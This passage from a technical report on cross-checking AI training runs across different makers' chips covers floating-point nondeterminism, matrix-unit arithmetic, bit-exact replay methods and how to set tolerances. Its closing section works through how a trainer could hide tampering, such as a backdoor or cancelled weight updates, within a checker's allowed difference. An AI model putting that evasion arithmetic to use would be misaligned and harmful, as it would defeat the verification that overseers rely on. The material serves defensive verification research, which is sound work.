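Both hardware and software affect how a chip computes exponentials. A language model uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities, both when it weighs the words of its input against each other and when it picks the next word. Chips only approximate them, typically by looking up a nearby value and correcting it. IEEE 754 doesn't require the last digit to be right, so two makers' approximations can differ. Software can avoid the built-in routine by computing the function from ordinary additions and multiplications, which do follow the standard. *Hawkeye* cites an existing library that reproduces such GPU functions on an ordinary processor, and treats matrix multiplication as the harder problem.

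Software affects results mainly through the reduction order, the order in which a long sum is added up. One entry of a matrix product might be the sum of 576 products. A kernel library can add them in one chain, or it can split them into three groups of 192, add up each group, and then add the three subtotals. The second method, called split-K, keeps more of the chip busy but rounds at different points.

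Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that the result depends on where the library cuts the sum and on the format in which it stores the subtotals. They also found that the size of the tile, the block of output entries that the chip works on together, makes no difference in an ordinary matrix multiplication, because each entry has its own running total whatever the tile size. NVIDIA's library, cuBLAS, chooses the method from the shapes of the matrices by rules that NVIDIA hasn't published. If a checker splits a batch differently from the trainer, the shapes change, and the library may add the numbers in a different order even on the same chip.

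The researchers found the cuts by using sums in which every product was zero except three, 1024, −1024 and 2^−15. They put the tiny number at the start of the sum and the two large ones next to each other somewhere after it. If all three are in the same part, adding 1024 erases the tiny number, −1024 cancels the 1024, and the result is 0. If the large pair lies entirely in a later part, it cancels on its own and the result is 2^−15. In a sum of 576 products on one of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the result changed from 0 to 2^−15 when the pair reached position 192, which showed where the first cut was.

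Even identical code may not always add numbers in the same order. The vendor's tools may rearrange an addition if the change meets their criteria for safety, and the driver finishes translating some programs into machine code only when it loads them, so a driver update can change the last digits of the results. In some kernels, the order can vary from one run to the next because they add each thread's contribution as soon as that thread finishes. DeepSeek removed this variation from the training software for its V4 model by giving each part of the chip a separate buffer and adding up the buffers in a fixed order.

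The order of addition also matters when many chips share a batch. Each chip computes a gradient from its own examples, and a communication library (NVIDIA's NCCL or AMD's RCCL) adds the gradients together. Suppose four chips contribute 100, 0.4, 0.4 and −100 for one weight, and the machine rounds each sum to three significant digits. Adding from chip 1 to chip 4 gives running totals of 100, 100, 100 and 0. Starting with chip 4 and then adding chips 1, 2 and 3 gives −100, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which is the correct total. Adding chips 1 and 2 as one pair and chips 3 and 4 as another gives 100 and −99.6, for a total of 0.4.

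A checker with fewer chips than the trainer would naturally add numbers in a different order. Software sets this order, so the two sides can agree on one beforehand. They can also agree on how to handle split-K and exponentials, but not on how the adder inside the matrix unit works.

### What is known about each maker's chips

Makers don't document their adders, so researchers have had to work out the designs by experiment. They give the chip inputs chosen so that each possible design would produce a different answer, then write a program that behaves like the design they have inferred. Finally, they run the program and the chip on the same random inputs, and any mismatch means they have missed something.

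Random inputs are necessary because nobody can design a test for a feature that nobody has thought of. Khattak and Mikaitis used them to discover that NVIDIA's V100 treats 1.5 × 1.5 differently from 1 × 2.25, although both equal 2.25. The chip adds the product of 1.5 × 1.5 without normalizing it, which leaves room for one more bit on the right. Two tiny products of 2^−23 therefore still count toward the sum, whereas they are lost when the larger product is 1 × 2.25.

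Xie and colleagues covered seven NVIDIA designs and two from AMD. Their simulator matched the hardware bit for bit on more than a million sets of random inputs for each instruction, apart from the internal codes that some chips attach to undefined results. Khattak and Mikaitis, at the University of Leeds, modelled eleven NVIDIA GPUs, and Khattak and colleagues followed in September 2026 with three generations from AMD. For 16-bit inputs and a 32-bit total, the Leeds models look like this:

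| Chip | Products added at once | Binary digits kept after the point | Final rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 | 4 | 23 | Truncates |
| NVIDIA A100 | 8 | 24 | Truncates |
| NVIDIA H100 and B200 | 16 | 25 | Truncates |
| AMD MI100 | 4 in FP16, 2 in bfloat16 | All of them | To nearest |
| AMD MI210 and MI250 | Adds in pairs | 23, rounding after each addition | To nearest |
| AMD MI300A and MI300X | 8 | 24 | To nearest |

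NVIDIA has kept one method of addition since 2017 and gradually widened it. AMD has changed its method with every generation, so a checker has to learn each one separately. The MI100 adds each group of products exactly and rounds only at the end. The MI200 series adds them in pairs and rounds after each addition. The MI300 lines up the products and cuts off digits much as NVIDIA's chips do, but adds the running total afterwards.

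*Hawkeye* reports a difference between NVIDIA's L40S and A100 that doesn't fit these models. It also finds that the two chips' matrix units have the same structure, and Khattak and Mikaitis find that they treat 16-bit inputs identically. On either description, both chips should return 0, so the A100's 0.0020 is either a mistake or the result of something outside the matrix unit.

Small errors in the models can go unnoticed for a long time. The text of *MMA-Sim* lists one stage of the MI300's adder as keeping 31 digits, but Khattak and colleagues showed that it keeps 32 (the simulator's code already had this right). Khattak and colleagues' own model of the MI300 needed four rounds of correction, one of them prompted by a single mismatch in 1.25 million tests.

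The final version passed ten million tests for each 16-bit format. If the model failed on more than about 1 in 720,000 inputs of the kind tested, the chance of passing all ten million would be less than one in a million. But multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes more than four billion operations of the size tested, so a model with a failure rate just under that limit would get thousands of them wrong. The true failure rate may well be zero, but random tests can't prove it.

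Chips from different makers sometimes use different number formats. The most common 8-bit format for weights, E4M3, has two versions. NVIDIA uses the one that goes up to 448. The version on AMD's MI300 only goes up to 240, and the same eight bits usually stand for a value half as large. A checker therefore has to convert 8-bit data before moving it from one chip to the other, and some values don't fit in the other version. AMD adopted the 448 version in its next generation.

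Much less is public about Huawei's Ascend chips. *SGEMM-cube* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyses how rounding errors build up in the Ascend 910A's 16-bit Cube units, in order to get nearly 32-bit accuracy from them. It assumes that the units round to nearest when they add, which would make them more like AMD's than NVIDIA's. The paper says that this assumption is unverified and that tests like those on NVIDIA's chips would settle it.

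In *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs*, Huawei researchers Taghian, Peng and colleagues (2026) report that each element of the Cube unit takes in 256 bits at a time, enough for 64 four-bit numbers. That would also be enough for sixteen 16-bit numbers, but we can't infer from this how the unit rounds their sum. Google's TPUs multiply bfloat16 numbers and add the products in a 32-bit format, but that description also leaves the order of addition and the rounding unspecified. *MMA-Sim* and the Leeds models cover neither maker. So if an American and a Chinese lab wanted to check each other, the most obvious Chinese chip, Huawei's Ascend, would be among those whose arithmetic outsiders understand least.

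### Whole models on five makers' chips

A broader test is to run the same models on different chips without examining the chips' inner workings. In *Mind the Gap*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected about 4,000 real models, cut up their computation graphs (the networks of operations that make up a model) and recombined the pieces at random into 100,000 new models. They ran these with the same random inputs on NVIDIA's H200, AMD's MI300X, Intel's Max 1100, Huawei's Ascend 910B and an Apple Mac with an M4 Pro chip.

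Two outputs x and y counted as equal if every pair of entries satisfied

|x − y| ≤ 0.0005 + 0.0001 × |y|

so that if NVIDIA's answer was 10, another chip could be off by up to 0.0015. Of the 100,000 models, 87,840 ran on all five platforms. AMD agreed with NVIDIA on 99.8 per cent of them, Intel on 99.6 per cent, Ascend on about 95 per cent and the Mac on about 86 per cent.

These figures don't measure bit-exact agreement. For an answer near 1, the test allows a difference about 5,000 times as large as the one between AMD and NVIDIA in the hand-worked sum above, which was one unit in the last digit. The researchers switched off automatic conversion to lower precision, so the test probably understates the differences in large training runs, which rely on 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. They also used one accelerator at a time, so the test leaves out differences caused by the order in which chips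 combine their gradients.

Most of the disagreements in the study had little to do with ordinary rounding. On Ascend, 13 operators, the basic operations from which PyTorch builds a model, were faulty. Some returned wrong numbers, and others returned data of the wrong type or shape. Most were in the backward pass, which computes gradients, so they affect training in particular. A checker could easily mistake such a bug for an attack, or the other way round.

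Other disagreements came from cases with no right answer. When a program divides a positive whole number by zero, NVIDIA's chip returns 4,294,967,295, the Mac returns 0, and AMD's chip returns the original number plus one. Some operators return infinity on AMD and Intel chips but "not a number" on NVIDIA's. AMD's version of one common operation, batch normalisation, seems to replace such undefined values with values interpolated from their neighbours, so an error that is obvious on one chip can disappear on another. The order in which parallel work finishes also mattered. One operator gave the same output in 10,000 runs on NVIDIA's chip but three different outputs on AMD's.

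AMD's chip also missed many invalid memory accesses. It reported about 1,700 fewer than NVIDIA's and kept running, with output that looked plausible. If the trainer used AMD and the checker used NVIDIA, an accidental bug of this kind could let a step finish for the trainer but crash for the checker.

Some programs won't run on the second chip without changes. PyTorch has 488 operators with hardware acceleration on NVIDIA and AMD, but only 449 on Intel, 407 on Ascend and 332 on the Mac. Those missing on Ascend include fast combined routines for attention and for the Adam optimizer. The checker would have to replace these with a series of simpler operations, which can round at different points, and would then be running a slightly different program. Ascend also sometimes converts 64-bit numbers to a less precise format without warning.

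Compiling a model to make it faster adds another source of disagreement. One test compared the compiled and uncompiled versions of 77,291 models on each platform, using only models whose outputs had agreed on every platform. On Ascend and the Mac, about 1.1 per cent of the compiled models gave different results, often by a wide margin, which suggests errors in the vendors' compilers.

For whole training runs, Huawei's guide treats an average loss difference of more than 1 per cent between GPU and Ascend training as a fault. This is a sensible way for an engineer to check that a model still learns properly on the new chip, but it is a very weak test for tampering, because the loss reduces billions of weights to one number and two quite different models can have almost the same loss. Number formats alone can cause a difference that large. In one comparison on Ascend hardware, Taghian and colleagues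 trained with Huawei's 4-bit format without extra stabilising techniques, and the final loss differed by 1.55 per cent from that of full-precision training. With NVIDIA's 4-bit format, which they had to simulate, the difference was 2.00 per cent.

### How small differences grow during training

Whether a rounding difference grows or fades depends on the shape of the loss. In the one-weight model, each training step turns the weight w into 0.82w + 0.54. If two chips disagree about w by 0.0000001, they disagree by only 0.000000082 after the next step, and both still end up at the right answer, 3. For plain gradient descent, the general rule for one weight is approximately

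difference after the step = (1 − learning rate × curvature) × difference before

where the curvature says how sharply the loss bends upwards around the current weight. In the one-weight model it is 18, which gives 1 − 0.01 × 18 = 0.82.

A large network's loss also curves downwards in some directions, where the curvature is negative. With a curvature of −1 and the same learning rate, the difference grows by 1 per cent per step. After 1,000 steps it would be about 21,000 times as large, so a difference of 0.0000001 would become 0.002. Real networks don't sustain this growth for long, because the curvature changes as the weights move. This fits the finding by Kwok and colleagues that the distance between two runs doesn't grow exponentially. The distance can still become very large, as it did in the 78,000-step experiment by Jia and colleagues.

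Differences between makers also build up within a single sum. Rounding to the nearest number errs upwards about as often as downwards, so many errors cancel, and after 10,000 additions the total error is typically around 100 times that of one addition. Truncation always errs towards zero, so if the terms mostly have the same sign, the errors add up and the total error could be thousands of times that of one addition.

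Khattak and colleagues saw a similar effect when they used their models to multiply matrices with increasingly long sums. With 16-bit inputs, NVIDIA's B200 had a consistently larger error than any of the AMD chips, and the error grew with the length of the sum. They attribute this to truncation. In another experiment, a signal-processing calculation with 250 rounds of matrix multiplication, results differed between makers, but too little to see in a plot of the main results, so repetition alone doesn't always make the differences large.

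A checker who compares NVIDIA with AMD therefore shouldn't expect the honest differences to scatter evenly around zero. Some will lean consistently in one direction, and a tolerance set for random noise could flag an honest run because of truncation alone.

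## Can different chips be made to give identical results?

If two makers' chips returned identical bits, a checker wouldn't need a tolerance, because any difference would mean a fault or tampering. Researchers have tried four ways to make the results identical. The trainer can record how it rounded, so the checker can round the same way. Both sides can add numbers in an agreed order. The checker can imitate the trainer's chip in software. Or both sides can use arithmetic that gives the same total in any order. Nearly all the tests so far compare one NVIDIA chip with another, or with an ordinary processor.

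### Recording the close calls

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh introduced rounding logs in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. Differences between chips' results usually start in the last digits. If both chips compute each layer of the network in 64 bits and then round the output to 32, the rounding should remove most of these differences.

Rounding doesn't remove every difference. Suppose both sides round to two decimal places, and the trainer computes 1.23501 while the checker computes 1.23499. The trainer rounds up to 1.24 and the checker rounds down to 1.23, which turns a difference of 0.00002 into one of 0.01. To correct this, the trainer logs "up", and the checker uses the log to change its 1.23 to 1.24.

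If the checker copied every rounding decision, it would introduce new errors. For example, if the trainer gets 1.24001 and the checker gets 1.23999, the trainer rounds down to 1.24 and the checker rounds up to 1.24. A checker that copied "down" would get 1.23 instead. The trainer therefore logs a direction only when its value is far enough from the rounded one, and otherwise logs "ignore". This works as long as the two chips' 64-bit results are closer together than neighbouring 32-bit numbers.

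The researchers trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. They used three NVIDIA GPUs, the A40, the Titan Xp and the RTX 2080 Ti, and the trainer and the checker ended with identical weights for every pairing. When they rounded without keeping a log, the runs diverged. In an unoptimised prototype, the trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and the checker took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

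After compression, the log took up about 20 megabytes per training step for GPT-2 and 96 for ResNet-50. A GPT-2 step produced about 92 million entries, and the checker needed only about 21 of them to correct its rounding. But the trainer can't tell in advance which ones the checker will need, so it has to log every entry.

The log grows with the amount of text in a step, because every layer produces outputs for every token. The GPT-2 test used 512 tokens per step. The smaller of the two models in DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) used 75.5 million per step for most of its training, about 147,000 times as many. Even if that model had only GPT-2's few small layers, the log would take up about 3 terabytes per step. If the run is repeatable, the trainer could avoid storing most of this by replaying the steps the checker samples and logging only those.

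Low precision is a harder problem. Using 64-bit arithmetic to protect 32-bit results gives up the speed of 16-bit and 8-bit matrix units. A trainer could instead let the matrix unit add in 32 bits and log how each total rounds to bfloat16. But matrix units sometimes disagree in more than the last digits. In the example from Xie and colleagues, AMD's MI300 returns −0.25 where other chips return 0, a difference that no choice of rounding direction can remove. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) makes the more general objection that nothing guarantees the errors stay within the extra digits.

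The log also gives a dishonest trainer a little freedom. If it knows which chip the checker will use, it can work out where the close calls are and choose the direction of each. With 21 close calls, about two million (2^21) versions of a step would pass. Srivastava and colleagues argue that a trainer couldn't plant an arbitrary backdoor this way, because every version comes from the correct data and settings. They leave open what a trainer could achieve by choosing carefully among the versions.

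### Adding in an agreed order

Arun and colleagues, most of them at the decentralised-computing company Gensyn, avoid logs by fixing the order of operations in every calculation. Each entry in a matrix product is a separate sum, and their software library, RepOps, adds the terms of each sum one by one from first to last. The chip can still compute the entries in any order, or many at once. RepOps also replaces the chip's built-in exponentials and similar functions with its own versions. It uses 32-bit arithmetic that follows the IEEE 754 standard, so the same sequence of operations should give the same bits on any chip that follows the standard.

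Making results identical across chips slows training. Training a billion-weight version of the Llama language model took 67 per cent longer on an A100 than with PyTorch's usual routines, and 374 per cent longer on the older T4. DistilBERT, a much smaller model, took about four times as long on both. These comparisons understate the slowdown for large training runs because the usual routines were also working in 32 bits. *Hawkeye* reports that matrix units are at least ten times as fast as a GPU's ordinary cores for some calculations. The slowdown compared with normal 16-bit training could therefore be more than tenfold.

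All the GPUs in these tests came from NVIDIA, and each test used a single GPU. To train on many GPUs, both sides would have to agree on how to split the work and in what order to combine the pieces, which the researchers leave for later. They did show a GPU and an ordinary processor giving identical results for some Llama models, which is encouraging for cross-checking because the two designs are very different.

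It might be possible to get identical results while still using AMD's matrix units. Khattak and colleagues found that with 32-bit inputs, the matrix units of the MI100 and MI200 series add the products one at a time, in order, and round to the nearest number after each addition. This is essentially what RepOps does. An AMD matrix unit and NVIDIA's ordinary cores should therefore be able to produce the same bits for a 32-bit matrix product, provided that NVIDIA's compiler fuses each multiplication and addition into one operation, as AMD's unit does. This would be easy to test. The same approach does not work with 16-bit inputs, because the two makers' adders round differently.

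AI companies have begun to fix the order of operations for their own reasons, while still using matrix units. This gives them repeatability, meaning that the same type of chip running the same software returns the same bits every time. Repeatability is a weaker property than getting identical results from different chips.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a language model gave 80 different answers when asked the same question 1,000 times with all deliberate randomness switched off. The answers varied because the server grouped requests into batches, and its routines changed the order of addition with the size of the batch. The company then wrote batch-invariant kernels, which keep the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. Matrix multiplication was about 20 per cent slower than with NVIDIA's library. The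 slowdown on a whole server was larger, with a test on a smaller model taking 42 seconds instead of 26.

Others have since reduced this overhead. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, cut it to about 34 per cent. *Detent* (2026) gets close to normal speed, for generating text and for training that has to match it, by controlling how the software chooses among kernels.

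DeepSeek has done this for training at full scale. It replaced NVIDIA's matrix library with its own and fixed the order in which chips send each other data in the backward pass. *DeepSeek-V4* reports "minimal performance overhead" but gives no figure for the whole run. The company wanted repeatability mainly for debugging, so that if the loss suddenly jumps, engineers can rerun the step and find out why. This helps checkers, because a leading developer has already built something a cross-check needs.

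None of this makes chips from different makers agree. As Thinking Machines points out, a different GPU or a different version of PyTorch may give a different answer, though it should give that answer every time. DeepSeek ran one of its communication methods on both NVIDIA and Huawei chips and reported the speedup, but not whether the two produced the same bits. A cross-check still needs repeatability first, because other chips won't match results that the trainer's own chips can't reproduce. Wheeler's preliminary test, in which the suspect compiler has to reproduce itself, serves the same purpose.

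### Imitating the chip in software

An emulator can reproduce one chip's results on another chip that rounds differently. It can represent each number using integers and carry out the first chip's alignment, truncation and rounding explicitly. Integer arithmetic is exact on any maker's hardware, so a checker could in principle run an emulator of NVIDIA's matrix unit on AMD or Huawei chips.

An emulator would also give training an equivalent of the second compilation in diverse double-compiling, which training otherwise lacks. It would keep the quirks of the checker's chip out of the result, because a program that behaves like an A100 gives the same answers as an A100 on any chip.

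To build such a program, *Hawkeye* runs a series of tests on a chip. One finds which numbers the chip adds first. The test picks a group from the sixteen products and the running total, and gives them huge values that cancel out, such as 2^20 and −2^20. Everything outside the group is set to a tiny value, 2^−20. The test then repeats the calculation with the group set to zero. If the chip adds the group separately, the huge numbers cancel before the tiny ones are added, and the two results match. Otherwise, some of the tiny numbers are lost when they are added to the huge ones. On the A100, the only group that passed was the running total with the first eight products, so the chip must add those first. Other tests find how many digits the chip keeps, how it rounds, and how it handles subnormal numbers.

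The resulting emulators cover three generations of NVIDIA chips. They matched the hardware on all 100,000 random products of 16 × 16 matrices, and the paper also reports a perfect match on products of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. Emulating each of these larger products took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor, while an A100 needs less than a millisecond.

At that speed, nobody could replay a whole step of a large training run on one ordinary processor. A step of DeepSeek's smaller V4 model involves roughly as much multiplication as 43 million of these products, which would take about 65 years. The researchers consider their program a baseline and expect a GPU version to be faster. Even the slow version could settle a dispute once bisection has narrowed it to a single operation.

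Reproducing a model's results exactly requires matching every operation, not only the matrix multiplications. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) emulates the full forward pass of Qwen 3 4B, a language model with about 4 billion weights. For exponentials, Cankaya ran every possible 32-bit input through NVIDIA's circuit and stored the results in a 4-gigabyte table. NVIDIA doesn't publish the rules its matrix library follows, so the emulator relies on a catalogue of which routine the library uses for each matrix shape. The emulator also has to reproduce the compiler's changes to the code. In one place, NVIDIA's compiler had merged a multiplication and an addition from different parts of the code into one operation, which rounds once instead of twice.

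The emulator reproduced the A100's forward pass through all 36 layers bit for bit, for inputs of 32 and 250 tokens. For the L40, L40S and H100, Cankaya tested parts of the model separately, and nearly all matched. The exception was the H100 with a 100-token input, where the library used a proprietary routine that the emulator didn't cover, and 37.9 per cent of the numbers in one operation's output differed.

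To make such a replay possible, the operator of the original chips has to record:

- the model of chip
- the exact weights
- how the work was divided among the chips
- the versions of all the software, including any custom kernels
- the batch size in every forward pass.

Most of these stay the same throughout, and the batch size adds only one whole number per pass. The operator can therefore keep using its normal, fast software and leave the extra work to the checker. This is the main advantage over rounding logs and RepOps, which slow down every step of the original run, including the steps that nobody will check.

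Cankaya's emulator covers only inference, the use of a finished model. A training step also has a backward pass, and some of its fastest kernels add numbers in whatever order the threads finish, which an emulator can't reproduce because the order isn't fixed. One such kernel is the H100 version of FlashAttention-3, a widely used routine for attention, the part of a language model that relates the words of a text to each other. The trainer would have to use the routine's deterministic mode instead.

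Some optimizers are easier to emulate than others. Adam treats each weight separately and needs little more than addition, multiplication, division and a square root. DeepSeek-V4 uses a newer optimizer, Muon, for most of its weights. Muon puts each matrix of gradients through ten rounds of matrix multiplication, so the emulator would have to imitate the matrix unit during the optimizer step too.

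The emulator would also have to reproduce how the chips exchange gradients. In DeepSeek-V4, the chips convert some of the gradients to bfloat16 before sending them, rounding each one up or down at random. Each receiving chip then uses 32-bit arithmetic to add the numbers it receives. A checker would have to use the same random numbers and add in the same order. All of this can be recorded, but Cankaya's work doesn't show that the result would match over a whole training step.

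Khattak and colleagues at Leeds, and Xie and colleagues at Microsoft, have modeled AMD's matrix units, which is the hardest part of building an emulator for a second maker's chips. Cankaya expects the approach to work for AMD too. But for a complete emulator, someone would also have to reproduce AMD's exponentials, the choices its matrix library makes, and the order in which its communication library adds gradients, as Cankaya did for NVIDIA.

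For bit-exact checking by emulation, a checker needs an emulator of the trainer's chip. If an American lab trains on NVIDIA chips, a Chinese checker could in principle emulate them on Huawei's, using models of NVIDIA's arithmetic that researchers have already published. An American checker couldn't do the same for training on Huawei chips, because there is no comparable public model of Huawei's Cube unit. Huawei could fix this by publishing a specification, which outsiders could then test against real chips.

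### Arithmetic in which the order doesn't matter

Integer addition is exact as long as the total fits into the space reserved for it, so the order of the additions doesn't change the result. A matrix unit that multiplies 8-bit integers and adds the products in 32 bits has room for more than 130,000 products. If two makers' units give different results for such a sum, one of them is faulty or has been tampered with.

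Integers, however, cover a narrow range. Suppose a group of gradients shares one scale, and the largest, 1.27, is stored as 127. The smallest step is then 0.01, and any gradient below 0.005 rounds to zero. Gradients span a much wider range than this, which is one reason training uses floating-point numbers.

The Ozaki scheme gets around this by splitting each floating-point number into several 8-bit integers. The matrix unit multiplies the pieces exactly, and the software combines the results. In the same way, 1,234 × 5,678 can be worked out from four products of two-digit numbers: 12 × 56, 12 × 78, 34 × 56 and 34 × 78. This loses no precision, but the chip does four multiplications instead of one.

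Another approach is an exact accumulator, a running total wide enough to hold any possible sum without losing a digit, so that it rounds only once, at the end. Yang and colleagues put its width at 4,288 bits for sums of products of 64-bit floating-point numbers, and say that both this and the Ozaki scheme take several times the usual work. Products of the smaller FP16 numbers would need about 80 bits plus some room for carries, but bfloat16 would still need more than 500 because of its wider range. AMD's MI100 comes close to exact accumulation, but it adds only a few products exactly before it rounds.

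Training directly in low-precision integers would avoid the extra multiplications, but the resulting model might be worse, and how much worse is uncertain for large models. Taghian and colleagues tested 4-bit formats that were not plain integers, but the change in the final loss shows that coarse arithmetic can make a model noticeably worse.

Integers might be most useful for the exchange of gradients, which involves far fewer additions than matrix multiplication. In the earlier example with four chips, the contributions counted in tenths are 1,000, 4, 4 and −1,000, and adding them in any order gives 8. The two sides would still have to agree on how to compute exponentials and square roots, and on how to round each contribution before adding it.

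### Can the software stay fixed for a whole run?

Some engineers doubt that bit-exact replay can work outside a laboratory, because it depends on every layer of a software stack that keeps changing. According to Yang and colleagues, PyTorch's deterministic mode guarantees identical results only within one release on one platform. Intel's mathematics library guarantees them only if the program, the type of instructions and the number of threads all stay the same. Those conditions may not hold over a training run of several months. When Cankaya compared versions 11.8 and 12.1 of NVIDIA's software on the same type of chip, the values inside a language model differed by 1 to 5 per cent.

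A software setting called deterministic may not make results repeatable. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), a paper about memory use in language models, reports that a calculation on NVIDIA's GH200 matched its own rerun at only 30 per cent of positions. PyTorch's deterministic mode didn't help. The cause was an attention routine in one of NVIDIA's libraries. Disabling it made every rerun identical and didn't slow text generation.

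Cankaya replies that most of the stack is already deterministic and only looks random to people who don't know its settings. In Cankaya's tests on NVIDIA chips, repeated runs of language models gave identical results under normal settings, even on different physical cards of the same type. The only real randomness came from kernels that add numbers in the order they arrive. These were rare, and the cases in the tests came from routines for unpacking weights stored as integers. A software update can change the results, but it changes them the same way every time, so a checker who knows the version can allow for it. Results on the A100 didn't change between versions 12.8 and 12.9 of NVIDIA's software.

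The GH200 case supports both sides, because it shows that a kernel can be unrepeatable without anyone intending it and that an engineer can find the cause and switch it off. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* likewise considers the obstacles to bit-exact results for large models a matter of engineering rather than a fundamental limit, and DeepSeek's training software is good evidence for that.

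But Cankaya's reply is more convincing for replays on the same type of chip than for a cross-check. A checker with NVIDIA chips can install the recorded versions of NVIDIA's libraries, but those libraries don't run on AMD chips. Even if they did, a checker with AMD chips wouldn't want to use them, because any tampering in them would carry over to the check. It instead needs an independent imitation of each kernel in each version that the trainer used.

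Making different chips give identical results is laborious but feasible, at least for matrix multiplication. Yang and colleagues rebuilt the routines of NVIDIA's closed matrix library in Triton, an open programming language for GPUs. Their version matched NVIDIA's bit for bit on the H100, GB200 and GB300, apart from a bug they found in NVIDIA's library. It still used NVIDIA's matrix units, so anyone checking results on other chips would have to combine it with an emulator of those units.

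States that train a model together could make this easier by choosing their software with checking in mind. They could allow only kernels that both sides know how to emulate, and install updates only at a checkpoint, after the checker has updated its emulator. The trainer would sometimes have to wait for a faster kernel or a bug fix. For a checker deciding how to get identical bits, the options compare like this:

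| Method | Makers covered so far | Burden on the trainer | Burden on the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding logs | Three NVIDIA GPU types | Higher-precision arithmetic, 1.2 to 1.4 times the training time in tests, and a large log | 1.3 to 1.7 times the training time in tests |
| Agreed order in 32-bit arithmetic | Several NVIDIA GPU types, plus a demonstration on an ordinary processor | 67 to 374 per cent more time for a small Llama model, and far more compared with 16-bit training | The same slowdown, for the steps it checks |
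| Repeatable kernels | No match between different chips | From very little to about 60 per cent more time | Needs the same type of chip and the same software |
| Emulation | NVIDIA for a forward pass, AMD for the matrix unit alone | Keeping records and avoiding kernels with a random order | Very slow replay, and a new emulator for each type of chip and major software change |
| Integers or exact accumulators | Any maker in principle, but without a test on a whole training run | Several times the work, or a possible loss of model quality | The same arithmetic, for the steps it checks |

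## How much tampering could hide within an allowed difference?

Nobody has yet made chips from two different makers produce identical bits for a whole training step, so for now a checker using a rival's chips has to accept results that are only close. The checker must therefore set a limit on the difference, and an attacker who knows that limit can try to stay within it.

### Setting the limit

To set a tolerance, a checker runs the same honest work on both kinds of chip many times, records the differences, and puts the limit a little beyond them. Suppose the checker compares one number at every step, such as the change in a single weight, and the honest differences follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. With a tolerance of 3s, about 0.27 per cent of honest steps fail, so a checker who recomputes 3,000 steps can expect eight false alarms. With a tolerance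 of 5s, there would almost certainly be none. But if tampering shifts the result by 4s, the checker catches it 84 per cent of the time with the 3s tolerance and only 16 per cent with the 5s tolerance.

The same trade-off appears in *DiFR*, the method for checking text from language models. *DiFR* sets its threshold from honest runs on two types of NVIDIA GPU, the A100 and the H200. For one of the three models tested, results from the two GPUs differed so much that the standard test could no longer reliably detect a slight change in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. When the checker used the same GPU and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. The researchers also had to decide what counts as honest. They left one widely used program for running models out of the main comparison because it produced differences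 as large as those from a shortcut they wanted to catch.

DiFR sets its threshold using hardware that the checker trusts, but in a cross-check one of the two chips is under suspicion. If that chip behaved slightly erratically while the threshold was being measured, its vendor would gain a wider tolerance for the whole training run. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which was designed to find bugs in training software, offers a way to avoid this. It runs a trusted version of the program twice, the second time with inputs changed at random by about one rounding error, and measures how far apart the results are. A checker could do this entirely on its own chips. However, the random changes don't imitate the one-sided rounding of another maker's chip, so the resulting limit may be too tight for an honest rival.

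### Loss, weight updates and single operations

A tolerance on the loss is the weakest test, because the loss is an average and a backdoor affects very few examples. Suppose one training example in 100,000 contains the backdoor's trigger, and tampering raises the loss on those examples from 2 to 10. If the loss on everything else stays at 2, the average rises by 0.00008, or 0.004 per cent. Huawei's guide allows a difference of 1 per cent, which is 250 times as large. On test data without the trigger, the loss might not change at all.

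Even accidental errors can take a long time to show up in the loss. Jiang and colleagues describe a bug in a widely used training framework that made the model look up the wrong word representations. The loss took 4,000 steps to drift 3 per cent from the correct run, and developers typically allow a difference of a few per cent. Jiang and colleagues detected 11 known bugs in the framework and three new ones by comparing the numbers inside the model after a single step.

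Faulty chips give similar evidence. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's hardware tests and trained the same models on each of them and on a healthy machine. Healthy machines produced identical results, so any difference came from a fault. During pre-training, the loss on faulty and healthy machines stayed similar while their weights drifted apart. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) likewise find that such faults can look like harmless numerical noise, but can also push the weights permanently off course.

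An attacker can also manipulate an average. DiFR ran a lower-precision version of a model and adjusted its temperature until its average cross-entropy, the quantity language models are usually trained to minimise, matched that of the original model. A test based on cross-entropy then did little better than guessing, but DiFR's comparison of individual tokens still detected the difference.

Comparing the updated weights is a much stronger test, but a limit on their total distance still allows large changes to a small share of them. Suppose a model has a billion weights and each moves by about u in a step. The total distance moved is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or about 31,600u. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, or 316u, an attacker could completely cancel the updates to 100,000 weights, since the square root of 100,000 is also about 316. The checker should also set limits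 for each layer and for the largest change in any single weight.

Ma and colleagues saw how a small overall error can hide large individual ones. On one faulty machine, some forward-pass calculations contained wrong values that were off by a factor of more than 100 on average. Yet in a separate test of the same machine, the error in the whole gradient never exceeded 1.7 per cent of the gradient's size. The largest gradient error on any machine was 5.1 per cent.

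The tightest limits apply to single operations, such as one matrix multiplication. The checker gives both chips the same inputs for each operation, so differences from earlier operations can't build up. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) set such limits for running finished models. Using 50 sample inputs per model and four types of NVIDIA GPU, they recorded the distribution of differences for each operation and each pair of GPUs. They set the limit at each point of the distribution (the median, the 99th percentile and so on) to three times the largest value recorded there. Limiting the whole distribution stops an attacker from pushing every number to the maximum that honest chips reach only rarely.

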